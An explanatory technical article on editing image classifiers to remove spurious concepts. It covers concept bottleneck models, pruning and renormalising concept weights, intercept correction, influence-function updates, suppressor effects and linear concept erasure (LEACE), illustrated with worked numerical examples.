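# Correcting a classifier's reliance on spurious concepts without target-domain data

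## Spurious concepts, distribution shift and what an editor may use

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, which it learns from labelled examples. It may learn to recognise a class partly by things that regularly appear with it in those examples. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) deliberately trained a classifier to tell beaches, computers, motorcycles, stoves and tables apart using pictures in which every table appeared with a dog. Its accuracy on tables photographed with cats instead was 52%. Further training on pictures of the new kind raised this to 76%, so most of these tables could be recognised.

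A concept is a property that a person can name and a model can represent, such as "dog", "striped" or "water background". A core concept belongs to the class itself and stays predictive when the setting changes, as legs and a flat top do for tables. The training data come from the source domain, and the data the model will face in use come from the target domain. A spurious concept predicts the label in the source domain but not reliably in the target domain. The shifted class (here, table) is the one that appears with a different concept in each domain. Whether a concept is spurious depends on where the model will be used. If the classifier will only ever sort pictures from one dog-owning household, the dog is a decent clue. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, likewise allow that an expert may want to keep a concept that looks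 spurious but will work in practice.

A distribution shift is a difference between source and target. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) distinguish two kinds. In a subpopulation shift, both domains contain the same kinds of data in different proportions. For example, indoor dogs may be rare in training but common in the target. In what they call domain generalization, the target contains related but distinct data that was absent from training, such as the tables with cats. In one test, they trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, varying only the context of the training dogs. The training cats were always on sofas and beds, and the test set was 129 pictures of dogs with shelves. When the training dogs came with cabinets and beds, ordinary training got 84% of the test dogs right. When they came with boats and surfboards, it got 24% right, well below chance, presumably because the classifier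 had learned to treat an indoor scene as a sign of a cat. The best of four training methods designed for such shifts reached 34%.

Another response is to leave training unchanged and edit the finished classifier. This requires finding where the dog affects the decision, but in an ordinary network no single number represents the dog.

### Putting named concepts inside a trained network

An image classification network can be split into two parts. The backbone, a long stack of layers, turns a picture x into an embedding f(x), a list of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. The last layer turns the embedding into one output per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest output.

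*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space; for bird photographs, they were 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value and see how this affects the predicted severity of the arthritis. One drawback is that every training example needs concept labels. Another is that overwriting a value corrects the prediction for that x-ray but doesn't change the model.

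The post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) of Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoids both drawbacks. It keeps the backbone of a trained network and replaces only the final classifier with a sparse linear layer on concept scores.

Each concept first needs a concept vector, a direction in the embedding space that represents it. One way to find this vector is to take 50 pictures that show the concept and 50 that do not, run them all through the backbone, and fit a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The concept vector is the normal to that boundary, meaning the vector at right angles to it. The pictures can come from any dataset, so nobody has to annotate the original training data. For everyday photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 170 concepts from an existing collection of labelled images.

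The alternative needs no example pictures. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map into a shared embedding space, so if its image encoder is also the backbone, the text embedding of "stripes" can serve as the concept vector for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew the words from ConceptNet, a public database of relations such as "a cat has whiskers". The method works well for common objects and textures, but they found CLIP less reliable on specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in a skin lesion.

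With concept vectors c₁, c₂ and so on in hand, the concept score of picture x for concept i is

sᵢ(x) = ⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

where the numerator is the inner product of embedding and concept vector, and the denominator is the squared length of the concept vector. The score says how far the embedding extends along the direction cᵢ, in units of cᵢ's own length. The formula treats each concept separately, and this has a consequence for editing. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the "dog" vector is (1, 0) and the "cat" vector is (0.8, 0.6), which is plausible enough given how much the two animals share. A picture with embedding (2, 0) lies exactly along the dog direction and gets a dog score of 2, but it also gets a cat score of 1.6. Information about one concept that travels in the scores of others, or in the rest of the model, goes by the name of leakage, and deleting the dog score does not delete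 it.

The linear layer then computes the output for class k as

zₖ(x) = bₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢ sᵢ(x)

Here wₖᵢ is the concept weight, which sets how much concept i raises or lowers the score for class k, and bₖ is a constant. Fitting the weights requires labelled source data. The training objective adds a penalty to the usual classification loss, and 99% of that penalty falls on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This leaves each class with a list of concepts short enough to read. If the list shows a large positive weight for "table" under "dog", an editor can prune that weight (set it to zero) and may also renormalise (scale up the class's other weights to restore their original total).

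Concept scores leave out any information the chosen concepts don't cover, which can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes, the original network scored 70.1%, a PCBM with the 170 labelled concepts scored 52.0%, and one with 527 text concepts scored 60.0%. To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze the concept layer, train a second linear classifier, called a residual predictor, on the full embedding, and add its output to zₖ(x). The combination, PCBM-h, scored 68.0% with the labelled concepts and 69.1% with the text concepts.

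The residual predictor that provides this extra accuracy also makes edits less reliable. The concept weights of a PCBM-h are the same as those of the underlying PCBM, so they look just as editable, but the embedding still contains information about the dog, and the residual predictor can use it. Koh and colleagues had already given the general reason, which is that nobody can intervene on a single concept in isolation when a side channel runs from input to label.

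Concept bottlenecks include more than PCBMs. Enouen and Galhotra count any concept extractor paired with a simple final layer, as long as each concept has an explanation that a person can understand. The explanation may be a word or a set of image patches that all activate the same unit.

### How much data the editor has

Claims that a correction works "without target data" are hard to compare unless we know what the editor had access to. The table orders the possibilities from least access to most.

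| What the editor has | What it permits | Without target data? |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the spurious concept | Pruning its weight | Yes |
| Labelled source data | Reweighting or altering the training examples and refitting | Yes |
| Unlabelled target data | Measuring how often each concept occurs in the new setting | No |
| A few labelled target examples | Choosing among candidate edits, tuning settings | No |
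| Enough labelled target data to train on | Fine-tuning the classifier for the new setting | No |

Pruning a PCBM belongs in the top row. Yuksekgonul and colleagues correctly stress that the edit itself needs no data from either domain, although building the PCBM took labelled source data and usually some concept images. The edit also relies on knowledge of the target domain, because calling "dog" spurious for "table" is a claim about that domain, and somebody must have grounds for it. In their controlled experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues knew which concept was spurious because they had introduced it themselves, and they concede that such knowledge may be unrealistic in practice.

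Avoiding retraining is a separate condition from avoiding target-domain data. Enouen and Galhotra have a person mark the spurious concepts, then remove them and retrain the model on a reweighted and altered version of the source data, so their method needs retraining but no target data. Greedy pruning, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues use for comparison, repeatedly removes the concept whose removal most improves accuracy on the target domain. It refits no weights, but every choice depends on target labels. Pruning concepts by name alone needs neither retraining nor target data, while fine-tuning on the target needs both.

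### Four datasets

MetaShift sorts photographs from the Visual Genome collection into 12,868 sets across 410 classes, with each set showing one class in one named context. For example, table(dog) contains pictures of tables that also include a dog. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use MetaShift to construct five-class tasks in which one class is deliberately paired with a spurious concept. Enouen and Galhotra instead use a version built from another photo collection, COCO, to classify cats against dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious concept.

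*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often over water and over land. Anyone who tunes a method on that validation set is using labelled examples that resemble the target, which Sagawa and colleagues warn would not be available in ordinary practice.

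CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. In the version Sagawa and colleagues set up, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious concept is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) gathered 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to infer each person's occupation from the text after the first sentence. Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifiers got the occupation right, but did not close it. Later work often keeps only two occupations. For example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) trains a classifier on an "ambiguous" set of male professors and female nurses, then tests it on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and occupation.

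What source data can do depends heavily on how complete the correlation is. Waterbirds has 56 training pictures of waterbirds over land, and a method that gives them more weight can learn to distinguish the bird from the background. The table(dog) training set has no table without a dog, and the ambiguous biographies include no male nurse. Reweighting can't help in these cases because there are no counterexamples to upweight, so the knowledge that dogs and tables are different things has to come from outside the task's labels.

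### Measures of success

Average accuracy hides a classifier's reliance on spurious concepts. Sagawa and colleagues divide the data into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious concept (such as waterbird over water or waterbird over land), and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their conventionally trained network scored 97.3% on average on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The averages stay high because they weight each group by its share of the training data, and the smallest group makes up about 1% in both datasets. The worst group need not be the same before and after an edit, since the edit can raise accuracy on waterbirds over land and make another group the worst. For the five-class MetaShift tasks, where only one class changes its companion, accuracy on the shifted class is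 a more direct measure.

Whether a gain is large depends on how much there was to gain, and for this researchers use an oracle, a comparison method that has the target data or labels that the edit may not use. For Yuksekgonul and colleagues the main oracle is fine-tuning on target pictures; in the biography experiments it is a classifier trained on the balanced set. The share of the gap closed is then

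(edited accuracy − unedited accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − unedited accuracy)

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that split a language model's internal activity into separate features, uses this ratio to score the removal of spurious features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same three accuracies. In the opening case, pruning the dog concept and renormalising raised the classifier's accuracy from 52% to 62%, while fine-tuning raised it to 76%. The edit therefore closed 10 of the 24 points, or 42% of the gap.

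An edit's share of the gain from fine-tuning can exceed 100%, although *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes its oracle as a "non-comparable" upper bound. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on tables with books and tested on tables with dogs, pruning and renormalising raised accuracy from 60% to 78%, while fine-tuning raised it to only 72%. The share was therefore 150% (18 points against 12).

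## How concept weights are pruned and renormalised

Pruning and renormalising both act on the concept weights of a single class and leave the rest of the model as it was. To prune concept i for class k, the editor sets

wₖᵢ ← 0

To renormalise, the editor then multiplies each remaining positive weight of that class by a common factor:

wₖⱼ ← wₖⱼ × (1 + ‖w_pruned‖₁ / ‖w_kept‖₁)

Here ‖w_pruned‖₁ is the sum of the deleted weights and ‖w_kept‖₁ is the sum of those that remain, so renormalising keeps the total of the class's positive weights unchanged. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider only positive weights, for simplicity. They renormalise because a class that loses a large weight would otherwise be at a disadvantage against classes that keep all of theirs.

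If the editor deletes a share p of a class's weight, the remaining weights are multiplied by 1/(1 − p). Deleting 40% multiplies them by 1.67, and deleting 90% multiplies them by 10. The same factor multiplies any errors in the remaining scores. A class that relied on the dog concept alone has no weight left to scale up. Enouen and Galhotra list this among the ways removal fails without retraining, because a model that depended too heavily on the removed concepts can't perform well without them.

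### A table without a dog

Take an invented class "table" with an intercept of zero and four concept weights: dog 0.8, wood 0.6, legs 0.4 and flat top 0.2. A test picture shows a table with no dog. Its dog score is 0, and it scores 0.9 for wood, 0.5 for legs and 0.5 for flat top. The table output is

0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.84

The rival class "bed" has an output of 1.0 on this picture, so the classifier wrongly answers "bed".

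Pruning the dog weight alone doesn't change the table output here, because the dog term was already zero. The output was too low because the 0.8 that training had assigned to dogs contributed nothing. Renormalising redistributes that 0.8 among the other three concepts. Their weights total 1.2, so each is multiplied by 1 + 0.8/1.2 = 1.667, giving 1.00 for wood, 0.67 for legs and 0.33 for flat top. The table output rises to 1.40, and the classifier labels the picture correctly.

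Pruning by itself helps when the dog score is negative, which happens when the picture's embedding points away from the dog vector. With a dog score of −0.5, the unedited output is 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.44, and pruning raises it to 0.84. That is still below a bed output of 1.0, but it would exceed another class's output of 0.6.

Pruning can also make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose the table now has a cat beside it, and the image gets a dog score of 0.5 because the cat and dog concept vectors overlap. The unedited output is 1.24, which is correct only because of the dog score, and pruning lowers it to 0.84, which is wrong. This may be why pruning alone lowered accuracy on the shifted class in three of the ten PCBM scenarios that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested. In two of the three, the accompanying animal changed from a dog to a cat.

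Another picture shows a bed, again with a bed output of 1.0. It has some wood and some legs, so the three kept concepts give it a table output of 0.70, and its dog score is 0. The unedited and pruned classifiers both classify it correctly. Renormalising multiplies 0.70 by 1.667 to get 1.17, which is above the bed output, so the classifier now classifies the bed as a table.

In general, renormalising raises the table output of every picture whose kept concepts have a positive total, whatever the picture shows. If a rival class has an output of 1.0, renormalising switches the answer to "table" for every picture whose kept concepts total between 0.6 and 1.0. Some of those pictures will be tables that the classifier had been missing, and others will be beds. Whether the edit helps depends on how many there are of each. Testing on the shifted class alone can't show this, because that class contains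 no beds.

### What stands in for the deleted score

Renormalising looks like an adjustment to the weights, but a little algebra shows that it is also a guess about the missing dog score. Write K for the total contribution of the kept concepts. The renormalised output is

K × (1 + ‖w_pruned‖₁ / ‖w_kept‖₁) = K + ‖w_pruned‖₁ × (K / ‖w_kept‖₁)

The fraction K / ‖w_kept‖₁ is the weighted average of the picture's kept scores. For the dog-free table it is 0.84/1.2 = 0.70, so renormalising added 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. The renormalised model therefore behaves as if the dog weight were still there and the dog score were the weighted average of the wood, legs and flat-top scores. The amount added grows from zero as the evidence for a table gets stronger.

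Pruning alone, by contrast, puts a zero in place of the score, and zero need not be a neutral value. Training chose the table's intercept while the dog term was part of the sum. If s̄ᵢ is the average score of concept i over the source data, the term splits into two parts:

wₖᵢsᵢ(x) = wₖᵢs̄ᵢ + wₖᵢ(sᵢ(x) − s̄ᵢ)

The first part is the same for every picture, so it acts as a piece of the intercept. The second part varies with the dog and is what the editor wants to remove. Pruning deletes both and leaves the class with an intercept that no longer suits it. The correction puts the constant part back:

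bₖ ← bₖ + wₖᵢs̄ᵢ

This is equivalent to replacing the concept score with its source average, and it leaves the class's average output on the source data unchanged. It needs only one stored number per concept, and no target data or labels. Refitting the layer, by contrast, would also change the other weights and might give a different intercept.

To continue the example, suppose the source data have five classes of equal size and the dog score averages 1.5 on tables and 0 on everything else. The overall average is 0.3, so the correction adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the table output of every picture. The average has to cover all the classes, because averaging over tables only would raise the correction to 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the classifier would label nearly every picture a table.

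The table below gives the "table" output for four pictures. The "bed" output is 1.0 for all four, so the classifier predicts "table" wherever the entry exceeds 1.0.

| Edit | What replaces the dog score | Table, dog score 0 | Table, dog score −0.5 | Bed, dog score 0 | Bed, dog score 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| Prune | Zero | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
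| Prune and correct the intercept | Source average (0.3) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Prune and renormalise | Weighted average of the picture's kept scores | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The last column is a bed with a dog on it, which the unedited classifier takes for a table. Pruning alone corrects this error, but renormalising brings it back. The intercept correction gets all four pictures right, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. If the dog score had averaged 1.0 on tables, the correction would have been 0.16, leaving the dog-free tables tied with the bed. The correction also favours the edited class, though with these numbers it does so less than renormalising. Applying both would compensate twice for the same loss, bringing the dog-free table to 1.64 and the bed to 1.41.

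Some models don't need the correction. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) standardises each concept score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, so zero is the source average. The PCBM score formula doesn't include this centring.

Researchers face the same choice when they ablate an internal part of a network by replacing its output with either zero or its average. If the output is normally around 5, the later layers have never received a zero from that part, so the average disturbs them less.

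Editing a PCBM-h also creates a mismatch between its concept layer and its residual predictor. The predictor was trained to correct the original layer's errors, and it keeps making the same adjustments after the edit changes the layer's output.

### One class or every class

Yuksekgonul and colleagues prune a concept for one class at a time, which matters when a concept is spurious for one class and useful for another. For example, if every car in the training images is in snow, "snow" is spurious for "car" but may be a good clue for "snowboard". A per-class edit can remove the weight of "snow" for "car" while keeping its weight for "snowboard".

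Editing the weights for one class does not remove what other classes learned from the same coincidence. If dogs appeared only with tables in the training data, the classifier may also have learned a negative weight on "dog" for the class "bed". Pruning the positive weight on "dog" for "table" leaves that negative weight in place, so a dog on a bed still lowers the score for "bed".

Enouen and Galhotra have an expert give one yes-or-no answer per concept, and they remove each rejected concept for every class. This takes less of the expert's time and also removes the leftover negative weights. They acknowledge that it doesn't directly account for concepts that are spurious for only some classes.

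Overwriting a concept score also affects every class, but only for one picture. When their model classified a strainer as a poke bonnet (a kind of hat), Oikarinen and colleagues corrected the prediction by changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to zero.

The newest variant works on a model that has no single weight per concept and class. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, replace the linear layer with two layers of a different kind. The first combines the concept scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on the training data, into a handful of nodes, and the second combines the nodes into class outputs. Each node computes

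Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ + Σⱼ<ₗ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)]

where the u's are the concept scores and all the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The minimum of two scores is high only when both concepts are present, and the maximum is high when either one is.

To remove a concept, Kazmierczak and colleagues set every first-layer weight on that concept, or on a pair that includes it, to zero in all nodes. They then multiply each node's remaining weights by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Suppose a node has weights of 0.3 on dog, 0.3 on wood, 0.2 on legs and 0.2 on the minimum of dog and wood. Removing dog sets the first and last of these weights to zero. The other two then double, to 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for legs.

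Kazmierczak and colleagues measure a concept's contribution to a node by its Shapley value, which is the concept's own weight plus half of each of its pair weights. For "dog" this is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, but removing "dog" takes away 0.5, because it also deletes the half of the pair weight credited to "wood". The remaining weights must then be rescaled, because a node's weights always sum to 1 in this model. The classes share the nodes, so the removal affects every class that uses them.

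### Moving weight between two classes

An editor can also strengthen a better concept's weight and leave the spurious one unchanged. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, using a bottleneck of 4,505 concepts. They used the language model GPT-3 to propose concepts and trained a layer to match how strongly CLIP associates each one with a picture, so they needed no concept labels.

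Correcting a misclassified picture starts with ruling out causes that changing a weight can't fix: a wrong or ambiguous label, a missing concept, or a concept score that doesn't match the picture. If none of these applies, the next step is to choose a concept that is strongly present in the picture and matters for the true class but not for the wrongly predicted one. The concept's weight then goes up by Δw for the true class and down by the same amount for the wrong class. For a hamper misclassified as a shopping basket, the chosen concept was "made of rope or string", because hampers are more often woven.

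The size of the change follows from the outputs. Let Δa be the wrong class's lead, s the concept score and m the margin by which the true class should win. The edit shifts the difference between the two outputs by 2Δw·s, so

Δw = (Δa + m) / (2s)

Oikarinen and colleagues typically set the margin m between 0.2 and 2. For the dog-free table, the bed output leads the table output by 0.16. With "flat top" as the concept (score 0.5) and a margin of 0.2, Δw is 0.36, so the table output rises by 0.18 to 1.02 and the bed output falls by 0.18 to 0.82.

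The choice of concept matters a good deal. With "wood" (score 0.9), Δw would be only 0.20, but for an equally wooden bed, the table score would rise from 0.70 to 0.88 and the bed score would fall from 1.0 to 0.82, so the classifier would now label it a table. Whichever concept is chosen, the dog weight stays at 0.8, so the classifier still labels a bed with a dog on it a table.

Five such edits changed ten of the layer's 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation set and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The ten affected classes had 500 validation pictures in total, so accuracy on those classes rose by 4.2 percentage points. Oikarinen and colleagues describe these as the beneficial edits they found in a quick exploration, so a typical edit would probably do less well. They advise checking each edit on validation data,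 because its effect on other pictures is hard to predict.

These edits addressed ordinary errors in the domain the model was trained for. To use the method against a distribution shift, an editor would need at least one labelled, misclassified image that reflects the shift. If that image came from the target domain, the edit would depend on target data.

### Approximating a model trained without the concept

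All the edits described so far leave most weights at values learned while the spurious concept was available. Retraining without that concept would let the other weights adjust, but it can take hours. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) use a single step to estimate the result of retraining.

Their tool is the influence function, a formula from statistics for how a fitted model would change if its training data changed slightly. At the end of training, the weights sit at (or near) a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. Removing a concept changes the loss, and the old weights now sit on a slope. The update moves them towards the new minimum:

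W ← W − H⁻¹ Σₙ gₙ

Here gₙ is the slope of the loss on training example n, computed with the removed concept's score held at zero, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This one step would reach the new minimum exactly if the loss were quadratic, but for a real classifier it ends up nearby. In a deep network H may have no usable inverse, so Hu and colleagues replace it with an approximation that is always invertible and faster to compute.

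Removing a concept also makes the layer smaller, and the formula can't compare sets of weights of different sizes. Hu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the concept's slot and fixing its input at zero. They prove that, for a linear layer, a model retrained with the slot held at zero gives the same outputs as one retrained without the slot. In both models the other weights have already adapted, so the proof doesn't show that pruning alone is equivalent to retraining.

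They use the original kind of concept bottleneck, in which the network learns the concepts from labels, so they update the concept predictor first and then the final layer. A PCBM would need only the final-layer update, because each of its concept vectors is fitted separately and removing one leaves the others unchanged.

With one randomly chosen concept removed, full retraining on the knee x-rays took 259 minutes and reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.845. The one-step update took 2.4 minutes and reached 0.840. On the bird photographs, with ten concepts removed, full retraining took 87 minutes and reached 0.781, while the update took about 35 seconds and reached 0.779. The comparison doesn't include plain pruning, so it doesn't show how much the update adds beyond deleting the weights.

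*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), uses the same update for removing concepts and adds another for new training data. The gap between the edited and retrained models was somewhat larger on a set of 1,011 skin-lesion images, with F1 scores of 0.761 and 0.770 respectively. Lin and colleagues also tested whether errors build up over repeated edits. They corrupted 10% of the bird concepts and removed the damage in ten rounds, each starting from the previous round's approximate model. The edited model scored below the retrained one throughout, but the gap didn't widen.

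The influence-function edits need far more data than pruning does. They sum over every training example, so whoever edits the model must still have the labelled source data. The first update also needs the concept labels. None of this data comes from the target domain.

Approximating a retrained model is also a doubtful goal when the concept is spurious. It is a sensible standard when concepts are removed at random or noise is cleaned up, as both teams did. In the dog example, the same pictures would still show a dog beside every table, so retraining on them could raise the weight of any other concept whose score reflects the dog's presence. Enouen and Galhotra change the source data before retraining to guard against this.

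## When theory says removal helps and when it hurts

Whether pruning helps depends on how the classifier learned to use its other scores while the spurious concept was available. We can work this out exactly for a classifier with only two concept scores.

Let the label y be +1 for tables and −1 for everything else, with both equally likely. In the source domain, the core score averages +1 on tables and −1 on other pictures. The spurious score, for dogs, averages +2 on tables and −2 on other pictures, so it predicts the label better. Within each class, both scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and have correlation ρ, which would be positive if, say, sharp and well-lit photographs raise both scores. The target domain is the same except that dogs are equally common with and without tables, so the spurious score averages 0 in both classes.

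The classifier multiplies each score by its weight, adds the two, and answers "table" when the sum is positive. Its accuracy is

Φ(w·m / √(wᵀΣw))

Here w is the pair of weights, m is the pair of average scores on tables, and Σ is the covariance matrix, with ones on the diagonal and ρ off it. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. In the source domain m is μ = (1, 2), and the most accurate weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Inverting Σ gives, up to a positive factor,

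core weight = 1 − 2ρ, spurious weight = 2 − ρ

With ρ = 0, the weights are 1 and 2, and the weighted sum has standard deviation √5. Source accuracy is Φ(5/√5), or 99%. In the target domain, m is (1, 0), so accuracy drops to Φ(1/√5), or 67%. Pruning the dog weight leaves only the core score and gives Φ(1), or 84%, the highest accuracy the core score allows.

With ρ = 0.6, the weights are −0.2 and 1.4. The sum has variance 0.04 + 1.96 − 0.336 = 1.664 and standard deviation 1.29. Source accuracy is Φ(2.6/1.29), still 98%, and target accuracy is Φ(−0.2/1.29), or 44%. Pruning leaves only the core score with its negative weight, so the classifier predicts "table" when the evidence is against a table. Its accuracy is then Φ(−1), or 16%.

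| ρ | Core weight, spurious weight | Source, unedited | Target, unedited | Target, pruned | Target, best weights on both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 2.0 | 99% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.4, 1.7 | 98% | 59% | 84% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0, 1.5 | 98% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.6 | −0.2, 1.4 | 98% | 44% | 16% | 89% |

An editor can anticipate harm from pruning by first checking the core weight in the list of concepts. Source accuracy is not a useful indicator because it barely changes from row to row.

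### Why a good clue can get a negative weight

The core score's negative weight comes from suppression, not from a training error. A suppressor is a variable that gets its weight by cancelling noise in another variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. One measurement is a signal plus a disturbance, and a second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the second gets a weight of −1 although it contains no signal. Unlike that second measurement, the core score in the table classifier carries information about the label. But once ρ exceeds 0.5, using the core score to cancel the variation it shares with the dog score helps the classifier more than using that information directly. After pruning, there is nothing left to cancel, so the negative weight is wrong.

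Renormalising can't fix this, because it multiplies the kept weights by a positive factor, so a negative weight stays negative. When ρ = 0.6, the formula doesn't apply, since no positive weight remains to scale up. Scaling the −0.2 weight anyway would leave accuracy at 16%, because the prediction depends only on the sign of the sum. Refitting on source data with only the core score does fix it, giving that score a positive weight and 84% accuracy in the target domain for any ρ. In a PCBM, the sparsity penalty may push a small negative weight to zero, which would bring the pruned model closer to the ρ = 0.5 row.

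The last column of the table shows that the dog score can help even when it has no relation to the label by itself. At ρ = 0.6, the best target weights are proportional to (1, −0.6), so the dog score is now the suppressor, and using it raises accuracy from 84% to 89%. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-feature task of this kind, where the best possible classifier generally needs the uninformative feature.

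A more general argument for removal appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Take a predictor h and form h̄ by averaging its output over the spurious feature while holding the core features fixed. Then, in the domain where the model will be used,

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes, so averaging it out can only lower the squared error. The equation holds if the spurious feature gives no further information about the label once the core features are known. This condition is met at ρ = 0, where averaging amounts to pruning (setting a weight to zero), but it fails at ρ = 0.6, where the two operations differ.

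### What the other scores still carry

The two-concept case also assumes that deleting the dog score deletes the dog. In a PCBM every score is a linear function of the embedding, so the output for a class is too:

z(x) = b + ⟨f(x), v⟩, with v = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖²

Suppose adding a dog to a picture moves its embedding by δ. Pruning removes the dog's own term from v, but the edited output ignores the dog only if the rest of v is perpendicular to δ. Take the earlier vectors, (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6) for "cat", with weights of 0.8 and 0.5. A dog that moves the embedding by (2, 0) raises the output by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 through the dog score and by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 through the cat score. Pruning "dog" removes only the 1.6, so a third of the dog's effect remains. In a PCBM-h, the residual predictor adds its own vector to v, and that vector need not be perpendicular to δ either.

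Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* that linear layers tend to make this worse. A class output often jumps once a concept score passes some threshold and is flat elsewhere. A straight line fits that shape badly, so training also gives weight to correlated concepts to make up the difference. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the linear layer gave "frog" positive weights on "horse's foot", "bird's foot" and "feline". To test this directly, Bénard and colleagues added irrelevant concepts whose scores mixed the real scores with noise. Sparse linear layers selected about half of them, while the proposed alternative, which builds each class output from curved functions of single concepts, selected far fewer.

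They also prove that, in the ideal case, their decomposition assigns exactly zero to any concept that adds nothing to the relevant ones. But a concept counts as relevant here if it helps predict the label in the training distribution. If a dog appears beside every table in the training images, the dog is relevant by this definition, so the theorem guarantees a zero for concepts that only stand in for the dog, but not for the dog itself.

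A residual predictor can also get worse when a person corrects a wrong concept value while the residual stays fixed. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) construct cases where this correction raises the expected loss by any chosen amount. This can happen even when the residual holds nearly all the label information that the concepts miss and each concept's information stays in its own score, however closely those two conditions are met. The label predictor had learned what each combination of concept value and residual meant, and the correction produces a combination with a different meaning. The result is an existence proof about corrected values and doesn't show that such harm is typical, but pruning a PCBM-h creates the same kind of mismatch.

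### Erasing the concept from the embedding

An editor can avoid leakage between scores by changing the embedding before the model computes any of them. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average embedding is the same with and without the concept. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group of pictures is at least its loss on the group's average embedding. If the pictures with and without the concept share an average, the classifier does no better than it would by giving every picture one fixed answer.

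The eraser, also named LEACE, equalises these averages while changing the embeddings as little as possible in mean squared distance:

r(e) = e − A⁺PA(e − ē)

Here e is an embedding and ē is the average embedding. The matrix A rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, P projects onto the direction associated with the concept, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, the method replaces the embedding's component along a single direction with the average of that component, so no separate intercept correction is needed.

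A PCBM-h, including its residual predictor, is linear in the embedding, so after erasure its average output is the same for pictures with and without the dog. Pruning does not guarantee this. The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers and to averages over the data used to fit the eraser. A non-linear classifier may still recover the concept from the erased embedding. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every such classifier without badly damaging the embedding is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

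They tested the eraser on biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, using embeddings from the language model BERT. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

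A gap can survive because erasure equalises the averages for men and women across all occupations, while the gap compares men and women within one occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that equality overall and equality within each class conflict when a binary label and a binary concept are associated. In that case, a linearly erased embedding that still carries linear information about the label must also carry linear information about the concept within at least one class.

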